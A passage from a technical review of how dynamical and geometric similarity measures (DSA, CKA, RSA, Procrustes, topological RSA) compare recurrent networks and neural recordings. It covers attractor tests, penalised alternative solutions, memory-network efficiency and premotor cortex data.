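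The preprint also describes a bending test on a line attractor, in which the DSA score again stayed flat while Procrustes distance rose. But β was in this test's equation of motion, dx/dt = A tanh(βx) plus input and noise. With the preprint's matrix, displacements from the line decay at rate β, so doubling β makes the network return twice as fast. This makes the flat DSA score harder to count as a success, because DSA is supposed to detect differences in speed.

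### Cutting the ring

For the second test, Ostrow and colleagues removed c neighbouring neurons from the circle. Neurons in this network connect only if they are within a distance l of one another, so removing l neurons breaks every connection across the gap. The parameter

α = 1 − c/l

is 1 for the intact ring and 0 when the two ends no longer interact. If l is 50, for instance, removing five neurons gives α = 0.9. The simulations started with extra neurons, so that the number left after the cut, between 200 and 300, did not depend on α. The turning signal now had a fixed strength and switched direction at random, which kept the bump from getting stuck at one end of the line.

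Ostrow and colleagues used the fully cut network as the baseline, so their curve shows how the DSA distance changes as a line closes into a ring. The distance stayed near zero until α reached about 0.9, then jumped almost to π/2. They count every network with α below 1 as a line, and they attribute the early jump to noise in the data.

Another possible explanation is that DSA jumped at the right place because the ring had already closed before α reached 1. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) applies a theorem that a closed ring of states survives any sufficiently small change to a smooth ring attractor, even though the movement along the ring changes. When only a few neurons are missing, those on either side of the gap still connect. If the bump can cross the gap, the ring is already closed.

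The jump is also puzzlingly large. For two fitted matrices with 100 rows, the average overlap between A₁ and CA₂C⁻¹ over all rotations C is tr(A₁) tr(A₂) / 100, where tr is the sum of the eigenvalues. The best rotation gives at least this average overlap, so an angle near π/2 requires the product of the two sums to be close to zero or negative. If slow movement dominated both fits, both sums would be large and positive. Standing still and rotating by 18 degrees per step differ by only 0.31 radians. Closing the ring evidently changed most of the fitted matrix, and the speed or regularity of the bump's movement may have changed along with the topology.

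In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests with the original DSA and three faster versions that choose the number of directions automatically. All four were again insensitive to the bending, while Procrustes distance rose quickly with β. In the cutting test, all four began to rise at around α = 0.7 instead of 0.9, and Procrustes distance did not show the transition. The faster versions still detected it under strong measurement noise. A method that compared only eigenvalues was less sensitive and got worse as the noise increased.

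Because the result was repeated, it is unlikely to be an accident of one simulation, but the repetition used the same model, and two of the researchers had also developed DSA. Behrad and colleagues acknowledge that the delay settings can affect the result. The original tests used 1,000 retained directions for bending and 100 for cutting, although Ostrow and colleagues found that the cutting result also held with much larger fits. The evidence would be stronger if both tests used the same setting, chosen before anyone saw the distances.

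Together, the tests show that DSA can be insensitive to a large change in shape and still detect a cut in the same hand-built model. They do not prove that DSA measures topology. Doubling the turning signal would double the rotation that DSA fits but leave the ring intact, and Godara and colleagues object on formal grounds that DSA does not test for conjugacy.

### Topology without time

A measure can also detect the cut without using dynamics at all. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, developed topological RSA, which focuses on which states are neighbours. It starts from the same table of distances as ordinary RSA and transforms each distance d with a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u:

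- 0 if d ≤ l
- (d − l) / (u − l) if d lies between l and u
- 1 if d ≥ u

Differences among very small distances, which may be noise, disappear, as do differences among very large ones. A second version links states less than u apart and measures the shortest path between each pair of states along these links.

Suppose 20 states are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Neighbours are 0.31 apart, so a threshold of 0.4 joins each state only to its two neighbours. Removing one state leaves the distances among the other 19 unchanged, so ordinary RSA comparing those 19 before and after the removal gives a perfect match. But the shortest path between the two states beside the gap grows from 2 steps to 18, because it now runs around the rest of the circle.

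The example also shows a weakness of path lengths, since failing to record one heading would give the same result as cutting the ring. Lin and Kriegeskorte warn that path lengths depend on which conditions an experiment includes. Their demonstration used four figures of eight, flat or bent, whose lines either crossed or just missed each other. Ordinary RSA mainly separated the flat figures from the bent ones, while path lengths separated the figures whose lines crossed from those whose lines did not.

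The topological versions had a smaller advantage on real data. Lin and Kriegeskorte tried to identify eight visual brain regions across 24 people from responses to 62 images, and the topological and geometric versions did about equally well. The two also did about equally well at identifying layers of image classifiers when noise was low, but the geometric versions were better at higher noise. Lin and Kriegeskorte suggest the head-direction system as a future application because there is a clear topological prediction for it.

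Topological RSA could confirm that prediction, but like ordinary RSA it ignores the order of the states, so it could not show that the ring is an attractor.

### Different flows on the same ring

At least four kinds of dynamics can produce the same ring of states.

| Cause of the ring | When the input stops | After a nudge along the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Ring attractor | The state stays at its current angle | It stays at the new angle |
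| Alternating stable points and saddles | It drifts to a stable point | It drifts to a stable point, possibly a different one |
| Limit cycle of the network itself | It keeps circling | It keeps circling, ahead of or behind its old timing |
| Path imposed by the input | It leaves the ring | It returns to its old timing while the input lasts |

In the last case, the recurrent dynamics need not contain a ring, because a suitable input can drive even a leaky network around a circle. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) proves more generally that the set of possible inputs over time constrains the dimension and shape of the set of states. If a leaky network driven this way followed the same path as a ring attractor with a constant turning signal, the original DSA could distinguish the two only with noise, as with the decision circuits.

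Sleep provides a partial test in animals. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* reports that head-direction activity in mice forms a ring both when they are awake and in REM sleep. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* describes how, during REM sleep, the system disengages from the outside world and represents a drifting heading of its own. So sensory input alone cannot impose the ring, although one brain area could still impose it on another.

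A perfect ring attractor is also very fragile. When Ságodi and colleagues randomly perturbed the weights of a six-neuron model of the fly's head-direction system, its continuous ring of fixed points broke into 2 to 12 separate fixed points. In general, a small perturbation preserves the topology of the set of states but changes the flow on it, leaving either a limit cycle or a ring of alternating stable points and saddles.

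Such a change may hardly matter during a short trial. Suppose the heading drifts according to dθ/dt = −0.01 sin 4θ, which has four stable points. The drift is at most 0.01 radians per unit of time, so the error is below 6 degrees after ten units, but it can eventually reach almost 45 degrees. Ságodi and colleagues trained networks to remember an angle or add up turns, and most often found rings of this kind, with different numbers of fixed points. Networks that performed equally well over the 256 time steps used in training could differ greatly in how much they remembered later.

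A strict test of conjugacy would separate a perfect ring attractor from all of these networks, and many of the networks from one another, even when they behave almost identically on the trained task. Topological RSA would group them together. To predict how long a network will hold a heading, a researcher needs to know how fast the heading drifts and where the drift leads.

The speed can be sensitive to tiny changes in the weights. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes networks trained with wiring taken from maps of fly brains. After 40 steps, their heading error was between 0.3 and 1.6 degrees. Scaling all the weights up or down by 1% raised the error to between 10.3 and 27.9 degrees.

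## Networks trained to avoid the usual solution

Trained networks keep developing the same few attractors: stable points for the flip-flop, approximate lines for integration and rings for remembered angles. The tasks may require these structures, or ordinary training may favour them over others that would also work. William Qian and Cengiz Pehlevan investigated this in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* using iterative neural similarity deflation, a method that penalises a network for resembling one that has already solved the task.

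### A penalty on similar activity

They first trained a reference network in the ordinary way, by minimising its error on the task. They then trained a second network on the same task with an added penalty:

loss = task error + λS

Here S is linear predictivity, which measures how well a linear map from the second network's activity predicts the reference's. The weight λ was 0.05. The procedure can continue with a third network, whose loss includes one penalty for the reference and another for the second network. The second and third networks are called alt-1 and alt-2.

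Before computing S, Qian and Pehlevan removed the part of each network's activity that affects its output. Each output is a weighted sum of the units' activity, and two networks that solve the same task have nearly the same outputs. Part of one network's activity must therefore predict part of the other's, and penalising that part would conflict with learning the task. In a 128-unit network with three outputs, the penalty still applies to the other 125 directions of activity.

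For comparison, they trained 40 standard networks on each task, ten at each of four scales of random starting weights. All the networks had the same architecture and tanh units.

### How irrelevant activity can hide a solution

The penalty works only if a network cannot lower S while keeping the reference's solution. With CKA or RSA, a network could do this by reproducing the reference's activity in some directions and filling the others with large fluctuations unrelated to the task.

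Suppose the reference has one unit with activity a, and the second network has two units with activities a and 3b, where a and b are uncorrelated and have variance 1:

X = [a] and Y = [a, 3b]

Y contains all of X. But the variances in Y are 1 and 9, so

CKA = 1² / (1 × √(1² + 9²)) ≈ 0.11

With 10b in place of 3b, CKA would be 0.01. Other measures give very different scores for the same pair.

| Measure | Score |
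|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.11 |
| RSA on squared distances, if a and b are independent and normally distributed | 0.11 |
| Linear predictivity, from X to Y | 0.10 |
| Linear predictivity, from Y to X | 1 |
| CCA | 1 |

If b has no influence on a or on the output, both networks solve the task with the same dynamics, and the low scores are false negatives.

The paper's appendix defines RSA as the cosine between two tables of squared distances and wrongly concludes that large irrelevant activity in many directions drives this cosine to zero. Such activity makes all distances in the second network nearly equal, but the cosine between a table of positive numbers and a constant table is not small. If the reference's activity is normally distributed with equal variance in three directions, the cosine is about 0.77. The conclusion does hold for the more common form of RSA, which correlates the tables,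 because correlation subtracts the average distance first.

Linear predictivity from the second network to the reference closes the loophole, because the regression can ignore 3*b* and pick out *a*. CCA would also work, but it takes slightly more computation. Shrinking the copy of *a* would hardly lower the predictivity, since the regression scales it back up. The only limit on this rescaling is a small term that Qian and Pehlevan added for numerical stability. In a batch of 3,200 states, the copy's values would have to shrink to around 0.0006 before that term made much difference.

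A network could still avoid the penalty by learning a nonlinear copy of the usual solution. In the earlier example of three circles, a relabelling that reversed the outermost circle brought CCA to zero although both systems followed the same rule, and linear predictivity would also be zero there. A low S therefore doesn't guarantee new dynamics, so Qian and Pehlevan had to look for them separately. Penalising DSA similarity would have been more direct, but computing DSA throughout training would take too long.

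### Integration and memory without the usual attractors

On the context-dependent integration task, every standard network had a line of approximate fixed points for each context, and the state moved along it as the running total changed. The penalised networks instead oscillated around unstable fixed points and did not store the total by resting at them. In the standard networks, the two contexts occupied separate regions of state space, so a linear decoder could identify the context. In alt-1, the contexts differed in the shape of their trajectories, and only a nonlinear decoder could identify them with similar accuracy.

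Any network that solves the three-bit flip-flop must trace a cube in its output directions, because the correct outputs are the corners of a cube. The reference network had the standard solution, with a stable fixed point at each corner. Alt-1 had no fixed points that held any of the eight outputs steady. It had two groups of unstable fixed points, and saddles that seemed to lead from one group to the other. Alt-2 had a fixed point at every corner, but none was stable. Alt-1 and Alt-2 both performed the task with slight but noticeable output errors.

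A network's output can stay constant while its state keeps changing. Suppose one coordinate stores a bit by the rule x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)), while two others, which the readout ignores, spiral outwards from zero onto a closed loop. The fixed point at x ≈ 0.96, where the other two coordinates are zero, is unstable, but the output stays at 0.96 as the state circles the loop. This loop is an attractor that a search for fixed points would miss. The lack of stable fixed points in alt-1 and alt-2 therefore does not show that these networks have no attractors.

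The flip-flop task also rarely requires a long memory. Each channel receives a pulse about once every ten steps, and fewer than 1% of the gaps between pulses last longer than 50 steps, so a slowly fading memory could be good enough.

In the third task, MemoryPro, a network receives an angle, holds it through a delay and outputs it when a cue disappears. The standard networks stored the angle on a ring of persistent states that did not affect the output, then rotated the ring into the output directions to respond. In alt-1, the state kept rotating during the delay. Trajectories for different angles stayed in order, but the direction encoding the angle rotated with the activity. Alt-1 had a line of unstable fixed points instead of a ring.

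On the integration and flip-flop tasks, the standard networks predicted one another's activity almost perfectly. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found distinct groups of networks on the same two tasks, but their groups differed in architecture or activation function, whereas these 40 networks share both. Penalised flip-flop and MemoryPro networks could still partly predict the activity of the standard ones, but only through the activity that produced the output.

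DSA also separated the penalised networks from the standard ones on all three tasks. On the integration task, the standard networks formed loose clusters according to the scale of their starting weights, but these clusters were much closer to one another than to the penalised networks. Qian and Pehlevan used the same DSA settings throughout, with eight delays of ten steps each, so a single embedded observation spanned most of a 100-step trial. Linear predictivity and the search for fixed points also showed large differences, so the case does not depend on DSA alone.

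### Why the dynamics changed with the geometry

Nothing in the penalty refers to attractors or to the order of states, so its effect on the dynamics needs explaining. One likely reason is that S uses the same linear map at every time step. Suppose the reference remembers a number m by keeping one unit's activity at m, while another network stores m in two units as

(m cos ωt, m sin ωt)

At any one step, a linear map can recover m exactly, but the correct map changes from step to step. Over whole turns, the correlation between m and either unit averages to zero, so a single map for all steps predicts nothing. S is therefore zero even though the second network stores m perfectly.

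A network can therefore lower the penalty by letting its code rotate, which requires different dynamics from a stationary code, so the method favours oscillation. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find oscillating solutions, but not how common they are among all possible solutions.

Qian and Pehlevan argue that the oscillations carry information the task requires and are therefore more than a side effect of the penalty. They also cite Ritter and Chadwick, who found signs of rotating memory codes in monkey prefrontal cortex.

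### Performance outside the training conditions

To find out whether the penalised networks were only approximating the usual solution, Qian and Pehlevan varied the noise and the timing of the trials. Under conditions like those in training, the standard networks usually did better. Some penalised networks had the advantage when conditions became harder:

- On the integration task, alt-2 did moderately better than the standard networks when the input was very noisy, and it also coped with longer trials.
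- On the flip-flop, most networks performed almost identically, but alt-2 was moderately better at high noise.
- On MemoryPro, alt-1 was clearly better when the noise was high and the delay was long compared with the time for which the angle was visible. It was clearly worse when the delay was relatively short.

Alt-2 never beat the standard networks on MemoryPro, and Qian and Pehlevan suggest that it had simply not learned the task as well.

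These differences make it unlikely that the penalised networks are disguised copies of the reference, but they are weaker evidence that oscillation makes networks more robust. On each task, one alt-1 and one alt-2 network are compared with 40 standard networks, and whether alt-1 or alt-2 has the advantage depends on the task. Longer flip-flop trials also do not test longer memories if the pulses keep arriving at the same rate.

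### How much ordinary training varies

On other tasks, networks find a range of solutions even without a penalty. When Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks to compare the sizes of two pulses, the eight most common graphs of possible paths covered only 69% of them. For networks trained to compare two time intervals, the four most common graphs covered 88%.

Their interval reproduction task, in which a network times the gap between two pulses and then waits equally long before responding, shows how different such solutions can be. In one network, the state moved along a single path that ended in the response. The second pulse shifted the state to the point on this path that left the right amount of time. If the second pulse came too late, the state had already reached the end and the network had responded. In another network, the state circled on a closed loop until the second pulse sent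 it to a separate region. Both networks performed well on the intervals used in training.

Turner and colleagues could partly predict a network's graph from its activity on training trials. But the predictions confused the two most common graphs for interval reproduction, because networks with those graphs behaved differently only after responding. A comparison of geometry or dynamics that used only training trials could miss the same difference.

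The starting weights largely determine which solution a network reaches. In Turner and colleagues' two-unit task, some solutions formed a continuous family, while others lay in isolated regions of the space of possible weights. The activation function also affected the solutions. With ReLU instead of tanh, no network settled on a closed loop, and in some networks the activity grew without limit.

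*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several internal mechanisms for the same task and loss function. It cites earlier work on a memory task in which networks learned to encode information in either the phase of a rhythm or firing rates, depending on their initialization and training settings.

All the networks that Turner and colleagues trained on context-dependent integration had an approximate line attractor, but they still behaved differently. When the inputs summed to zero, the final output should also have been zero, but its distance from zero varied considerably, even among networks with very low training error.

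### Different uses of one line attractor

Networks with the same line attractor can also select the relevant evidence in different ways. Pagan, Tang and colleagues studied this in rats in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*. The rats heard sound pulses that varied in location and frequency, and the context determined which feature they had to judge and which they had to ignore.

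If a pulse pushes the state by a vector i, the state eventually moves along the line attractor by s · i. The selection vector s depends on the recurrent dynamics. A pulse must move the state further when its feature is relevant, so the difference between the two contexts, Δ(s · i), must be positive. With bars for averages over the two contexts, this difference is

Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

The first term comes from a change in the input, which can point along the line attractor or across it, and the second comes from a change in recurrence. In the following examples, the first coordinate is the position along the line, and the final effect is always 1 in the relevant context and 0 in the irrelevant one.

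| What context changes | s: relevant, irrelevant | i: relevant, irrelevant | Difference along the line at first | Difference in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | (1, 1), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Input across the line | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (0, 1), (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Input along the line | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks by gradient descent, and most relied mainly on changes in recurrence. An earlier analysis of such networks had reached the same conclusion, but its method could not have detected changes in the input. Pagan and colleagues used a method that could, so the preference for recurrence is not an artefact of the earlier method.

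They then engineered networks that used the other mechanisms, alone or in combination. These networks also performed the task, and their average trajectories resembled those of the trained networks and the animals. Ordinary training had therefore found only one part of the range of solutions compatible with the data.

The rats covered more of that range. In recordings from seven animals, the effect of context appeared almost at once in some cases and built up gradually in others, and it sometimes differed between location and frequency in the same rat. In theory, context should alter the influence of late pulses on the rat's choice as much as that of early pulses if its effect is immediate, but less if the effect builds up slowly. The neural and behavioural measures had a correlation of −0.73, in the predicted direction. This test can distinguish changes along the line from the other two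 mechanisms, but not those two from each other.

All these mechanisms use a line attractor, so a graph of fixed points could not distinguish them. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian might not distinguish them either, because the selection vector can change without changing the eigenvalues. Two networks, or two rats, can therefore match on both measures and still differ in how they select which evidence to use.

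### Separating the task from the training

Huang and colleagues found that more demanding tasks make networks' dynamics more alike, which fits the principle proposed by Cao and Yamins that harder tasks leave fewer workable solutions. But changing the training while keeping the task the same had a similar effect. In networks trained to compare two pulses, dynamics became more similar when Huang and colleagues added a penalty favouring either low-rank recurrent weights or sparse ones, with many weights near zero. A low DSA distance between trained networks therefore does not by itself show that the task requires the dynamics they share.

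Gradient descent may have a similar effect even without such penalties. *KPFlow* (2025) calls the tendency of trained networks to settle on low-dimensional solutions, such as fixed-point attractors, "dynamic collapse". It divides the effect of training into two factors: how small changes spread through the network's activity over time, and how the network's parameters can alter that activity. In the plain and gated networks it examined, the second factor limited the number of dimensions in which training changed the dynamics, whatever the scale of the starting weights.

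A simple memory task gives the clearest evidence that a preference in training can produce attractors. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied linear networks that receive a number and must reproduce it after a delay. The output does not matter at any other time.

A network can remember a number z for five steps by holding it in one unit with a recurrent weight of 1. It can also use a chain of six units, in which each unit passes twice its activity to the next. The first unit starts at z/32, and the last reaches z after five steps.

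| | One persistent unit | Amplifying chain |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared recurrent weights | 1 | 20 |
| Squared activity, summed up to the readout | 6z² | 1.33z² |
| Effect on the output of an error ε in the first unit at the start | ε | 32ε |

The persistent unit is a line attractor, because it can rest at any value. The chain has no fixed point except zero, and its activity disappears after the readout. A variance-weighted measure could easily miss the chain's early activity, which is faint but has a large effect on the output.

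Qian and Pehlevan found the same conflict more generally. Unless the delay is very short, the solution with the smallest weights uses a single direction of persistent activity, and gradient descent from small starting weights finds a similar solution. Minimising activity instead favours long amplifying chains, which are very sensitive to noise. Penalising that sensitivity stopped the extreme amplification but did not restore the single persistent direction, because activity still spread over more dimensions as the penalty on large weights became weaker.

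They then trained tanh networks to remember one of two stimuli and report it during a short window after the delay. When the penalty on large weights was strong, the networks stored the two stimuli at separate stable fixed points. When that penalty was weak enough compared with the penalty on activity, the fixed-point solutions disappeared, and the networks instead produced brief activity that peaked in the response window. The task was the same in both cases, so the penalty on large weights accounts for the fixed points.

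The result may not apply to the flip-flop task, which requires a correct output at every step and so has no silent period when the network could reduce its activity. On this task, alt-1 and alt-2 work without stable fixed points on trials of the trained length. Their outputs are slightly worse, which may be because the task favours stable fixed points or because the penalty itself reduced their accuracy.

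## Functional differences to which geometric scores give little weight

The six-unit chain stores a number z by doubling it at every step, and its activity is very faint for most of the delay. The table shows each unit's share of the network's total squared activity and how much the output changes if a disturbance of size 1 hits the unit at the step when it is active.

| Unit | Active at step | Activity | Share of squared activity | Change in output |
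|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | z/32 | 0.07% | 32 |
| 2 | 1 | z/16 | 0.29% | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | z/8 | 1.2% | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | z/4 | 4.7% | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | z/2 | 18.8% | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | z | 75.0% | 1 |

The most active unit has the least influence on the output, which depends most on the least active unit. Qian and Pehlevan found the same mismatch between activity and influence in linear networks that they optimised numerically instead of building by hand.

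### Saving weights or saving activity

Their networks run in continuous time:

dx/dt = −x + Wx + b u(t), with output y = cᵀx

Here x is the state, W contains the recurrent weights, b the input weights and c the readout weights. Without connections, a unit's activity would decay to 37% in one unit of time. A brief pulse of size z arrives at the start, and the output must equal z after a delay τ. Many combinations of weights achieve this, so Qian and Pehlevan chose among them by minimising

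E + λ(‖W‖² + ‖b‖²)

where E is the squared activity, added up over time, that a pulse of typical size produces. They fixed the length of c at 1. Otherwise a network could shrink its activity without limit and compensate with a larger readout.

When λ is large, the penalty on the weights dominates. For delays of at least one time unit, the best solution is W = αccᵀ, with α just below 1. Activity along c then feeds back almost strongly enough to cancel its own decay, so the state hardly moves, as on a line attractor. The input, the memory and the output all use this one direction. Gradient descent from small starting weights also aligns all three, but for delays longer than 2 time units it raises α above 1 unless something keeps the network stable. Activity grows throughout the delay and passes through the right value at time τ without settling there. For a delay of 10, the equations give an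 α of about 1.15.

When λ is small, the best strategy is to keep activity close to zero and amplify it just before the readout. In a network of N units, E cannot fall below τ/N, and a long chain with strong amplification reaches about πτ/N. With 50 units, the chain's E is roughly 0.06τ, whereas a persistent mode that holds the value 1 adds τ to E during the delay alone. Between these extremes, the best chain length grows roughly as λ^(−1/4) τ^(3/4), so dividing λ by 16 doubles it. These exponents apply to simple chains and may differ for other designs.

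Besides the chain, Qian and Pehlevan constructed another low-activity network from oscillations at multiples of one frequency. The oscillations largely cancel in the output during the delay and add up at time τ. With enough extra amplification along the readout direction, the activity this network needs also falls in proportion to τ/N.

### Measuring influence

To compare influence with variance, Qian and Pehlevan described each optimised network by a set of perpendicular directions in state space, which they call modes. The first is the readout direction. The second captures the activity that feeds into the first through the recurrent weights, and further modes continue backwards in the same way. They then calculated what happens to the output at time τ if a small push ε moves the state along a mode v at time t:

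change in y(τ) = ε vᵀq(t), where q(t) = exp((W − I)ᵀ(τ − t)) c

The vector q(t) gives the sensitivity of the final output to each unit's activity at time t.

In weight-efficient networks, the mode with the most variance also has the most influence on the output. As λ falls, the readout mode continues to account for most of the variance, but other modes come to have more influence on the output during the delay. These lower-λ networks resemble amplifying chains, although they also contain feedback connections.

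The number of recurrent modes is hard to infer from the activity. As λ fell, the number of modes grew, but the effective dimension of the activity, measured by the participation ratio, stayed low. The doubling chain's activity is also low-dimensional. Its six units have variances in the ratio 1 to 1/4 to 1/16 and so on, which gives a participation ratio of 1.67. Adding more units at the start of the chain never raises the ratio above 5/3.

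Faint activity has to be influential if the network is to work at all. The state at any moment of the delay determines the final output, so for z = 1

q(t)ᵀx(t) = 1

throughout the delay. In the table, the activity multiplied by the change in output is z in every row. If S is the squared sensitivity added up over time, it follows that

E × S ≥ τ²

A network can therefore reduce its activity below a certain point only by becoming more sensitive. In the discrete example, the product of activity and sensitivity, each summed over six steps, is at least 36. A single persistent unit reaches this minimum, while the chain has a product of about 1,820.

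### Robustness to noise

S also determines how much random noise in the units reaches the output, so Qian and Pehlevan added a penalty γS to the objective. When weights were only lightly penalised, the optimised networks came close to the minimum product τ². Their activity during the delay stayed near γ^(1/4) for a pulse of size 1, instead of almost vanishing as before. With γ = 0.01, the activity is about 0.32 and the sensitivity is about 3.2.

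The influential modes now had measurable activity, and the effective dimension of the activity grew with the number of recurrent modes. Variance and influence therefore differ most in networks that noise would easily disrupt. Among networks with tanh units, too, those with less activity made larger errors when noise was added.

This conflict between keeping activity low and resisting noise arises only when noise is measured in absolute terms and the size of the output is fixed. If only the signal-to-noise ratio matters, amplifying networks can be the best choice for memory, because they amplify the signal along with the noise.

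### A comparison with premotor cortex

The research on optimised networks was partly a response to findings from a premotor area in mice, the anterior lateral motor cortex. In *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification*, Pereira-Obilinovic, Daie and colleagues (2025) studied mice that heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds and then licked to the left or right. They fitted recurrent networks to 7,884 recorded neurons, with one unit for each neuron. They defined three coding dimensions that best separated the stimuli, choices and responses. The residual dimensions were those perpendicular to all three.

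The three coding dimensions contained about 20% of the variance. Pushing the fitted network along the choice dimension usually had only a temporary effect, except late in the delay. Pushing it along a few of the residual dimensions often reversed the choice, although each contained only 1–4% of the variance. The pushes were simulated, but Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues report that the results agree with earlier experiments that perturbed neurons in mice.

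Explained variance was also a poor guide to how many dimensions the fitted networks needed. Three dimensions explained almost 90% of the variance but were poorly aligned with the coding dimensions in the recordings. Using 12 raised the explained variance only to 97% but greatly improved the alignment.

Qian and Pehlevan asked whether general penalties on weights and activity could produce the same pattern without fitting every neuron. They trained networks of 128 units so that a single weighted sum matched the average recorded activity along the choice dimension. They varied the relative strength of the two penalties and the noise, and trained 20 networks for each combination.

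The networks were trained on each trial only until just after the cue to respond, and the rest of the trial served as a test. After the cue, the output decayed too quickly if activity had been heavily penalized in training, and did not decay at all if weights had been. Networks also needed noise during training to keep a stable choice when the cue came late or never came. Influential residual dimensions appeared as the penalty on activity increased relative to the penalty on weights. Overall, networks with an intermediate balance of penalties and some noise matched the cortex best.

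The match is qualitative. It shows that these costs are enough to produce influential dimensions with little variance, but not that evolution or learning minimises these costs in mice. Qian and Pehlevan note that a different cost, such as deviation from a normal level of activity, might be more relevant in a brain.

### Consequences for similarity scores

Qian and Pehlevan did not compute CKA or Procrustes distance for their memory networks. The way these scores weight variance suggests that they could miss influential modes, and this is easy to check in one case, the doubling chain.

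Suppose a second network consists of only the last two units of the chain. An outside source stores the number and delivers z/2 to the first of these units at step 4. The original chain holds the number for five steps and the second network for only one. Yet, over trials with equally many positive and negative numbers, their linear CKA is 0.998 and the cosine of their Procrustes angle is 0.968. Rescaling the angle so that 1 means identical gives a lower score, 0.84. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* explains that converting the cosine to an angle increases sensitivity to low-variance components, because the angle changes steeply when the cosine is close to 1.

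Comparing each time step separately would reveal the difference, since the second network is silent for the first four steps. Discarding weak components would hide it further. Keeping four components of the original chain preserves 99.6% of its variance but removes the two units with the greatest influence. Discarding weak components before applying DSA causes the same problem, because DSA rescales the remaining directions to equal variance but cannot restore the discarded ones.

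A variance-weighted score would also give little weight to the different dynamics that produce the outputs of the chain and the oscillating network when both use as little activity as possible. Almost all their activity then lies along the readout direction, so the score would mainly compare their outputs over time.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* provides evidence that data can score as highly similar to neural recordings while lacking some of their information. The experiment started with random numbers and adjusted them until they closely resembled a set of recordings under a chosen score. One set came from monkeys that had to judge either the colour or the motion of dots. Even with CKA near its maximum, the artificial data carried less information than the recordings about which feature the monkey had to judge. For the same recordings, a high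 Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but a high CKA score did not guarantee a high Procrustes score. The artificial data had no dynamics of their own, so the experiment tested what information the states contained, not whether that information had a causal influence.

Conversely, high-variance activity that matters little for the output can make networks look different. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks that started with either small or large readout weights. Small weights require strong activity along the readout direction, while large weights allow a weak component of the activity to produce the whole output.

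In one task, a cue determined whether the output should rotate clockwise or anticlockwise. In a network with small readout weights, the two largest principal components reconstructed the output with an R² of 0.99. In a network with large readout weights, the two largest components gave an R² of only 0.005, and the dominant activity rotated in the same direction for both cues. Reconstructing that network's output well took eight components.

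Schuessler and colleagues then compared networks trained on the same task, using a geometric measure that ignores rotations. Across tasks, networks with large readout weights differed more from one another than those with small readout weights. Some of this variation reflects real differences in dynamics, which were visible in the rotation task. But the largest gap was on the flip-flop task, where they saw no qualitative differences between networks, only noisier activity. This is limited evidence, from five networks per condition, but it suggests that noise may have contributed to the score.

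### Reorganising the units

A geometric score can miss a difference for reasons other than low variance. In the digit classifiers of Bertram and colleagues, the scores missed a change in what the individual units did.

Each classifier had two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, followed by a layer of 800 units connected to the ten outputs. During training, an additional loss compared the units' responses to a batch of images. It pulled together units that responded most to the same digit and pushed apart units that preferred different digits. For unit i, the loss was the average over all units p with the same preferred digit of

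−log [ exp(rᵢ · rₚ / 0.07) / Σⱼ exp(rᵢ · rⱼ / 0.07) ]

where r is a unit's list of responses, scaled to length 1, and j runs over all units except i. Bertram and colleagues gave this loss a weight of 10 and trained 20 networks with it and 20 without.

Procrustes R² fell from 0.950 among ordinary networks to 0.941 for the specialised ones, but this change, like those in RSA and CKA, was not statistically significant. Only the measure of how the units are organised differed significantly, falling by almost half. This measure, based on Gromov–Wasserstein distance, treats each unit as a point whose position depends on its responses. It tabulates the distances between units in each network and searches for the matching of units that brings the two tables into closest agreement. RSA also compares tables of distances, but these are distances between stimuli, and the researcher already knows which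 stimuli correspond.

The geometric scores did fall when the reorganisation was strong enough. In a separate series of networks, raising the weight of the loss from 10 to 50 lowered RSA from 0.968 to 0.897 and CKA from 0.982 to 0.936.

The specialised networks also used their units differently. Bertram and colleagues estimated how much each unit contributed to the output for each digit. The average overlap between the contributions for different digits fell from 0.463 to 0.407. Contributions were more concentrated, equivalent to about 316 equally contributing units per digit, down from 372. These changes are unsurprising because the additional loss rewards specialisation.

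The evidence for a difference in behaviour is weaker. The specialised networks were less accurate on digits at the three heaviest levels of blur, but the difference was significant only on average over those levels, not at any single one. On sharp images, they were slightly but significantly less accurate, at 98.3% against 98.6%. The loss also changed how selective the units were and how they were connected, so the experiment cannot show which change affected accuracy.

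These classifiers are not recurrent and have no flow field to compare. Bertram and colleagues tested dynamical measures only in a different experiment, which compared groups of neurons with the full populations they came from. The data included recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, and activity from several artificial vision models.

The researchers selected about 100 neurons from each population in two ways. One group covered the whole range of response types, and the other contained ten tight clusters of similar neurons. Besides the usual geometric scores, they used DSA, RSA at each moment, Procrustes analysis of trajectories, and the correlation between the speeds at which the states moved. They scaled DSA so that the full population scored 1 when compared with itself.

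DSA scores for the varied and clustered groups were similar in the retina (0.81 and 0.82) and in one set of recordings from the primary visual cortex (0.88 and 0.87). In another set from the same area, they were 0.88 and 0.74, but they varied too much between samples to establish a difference. Most of the other scores were also similar for the two groups. One of the exceptions was RSA in a recurrent model of the visual cortex, which was 0.88 for the varied group and 0.75 for the clustered one. The measure of unit organisation consistently favoured the varied groups.

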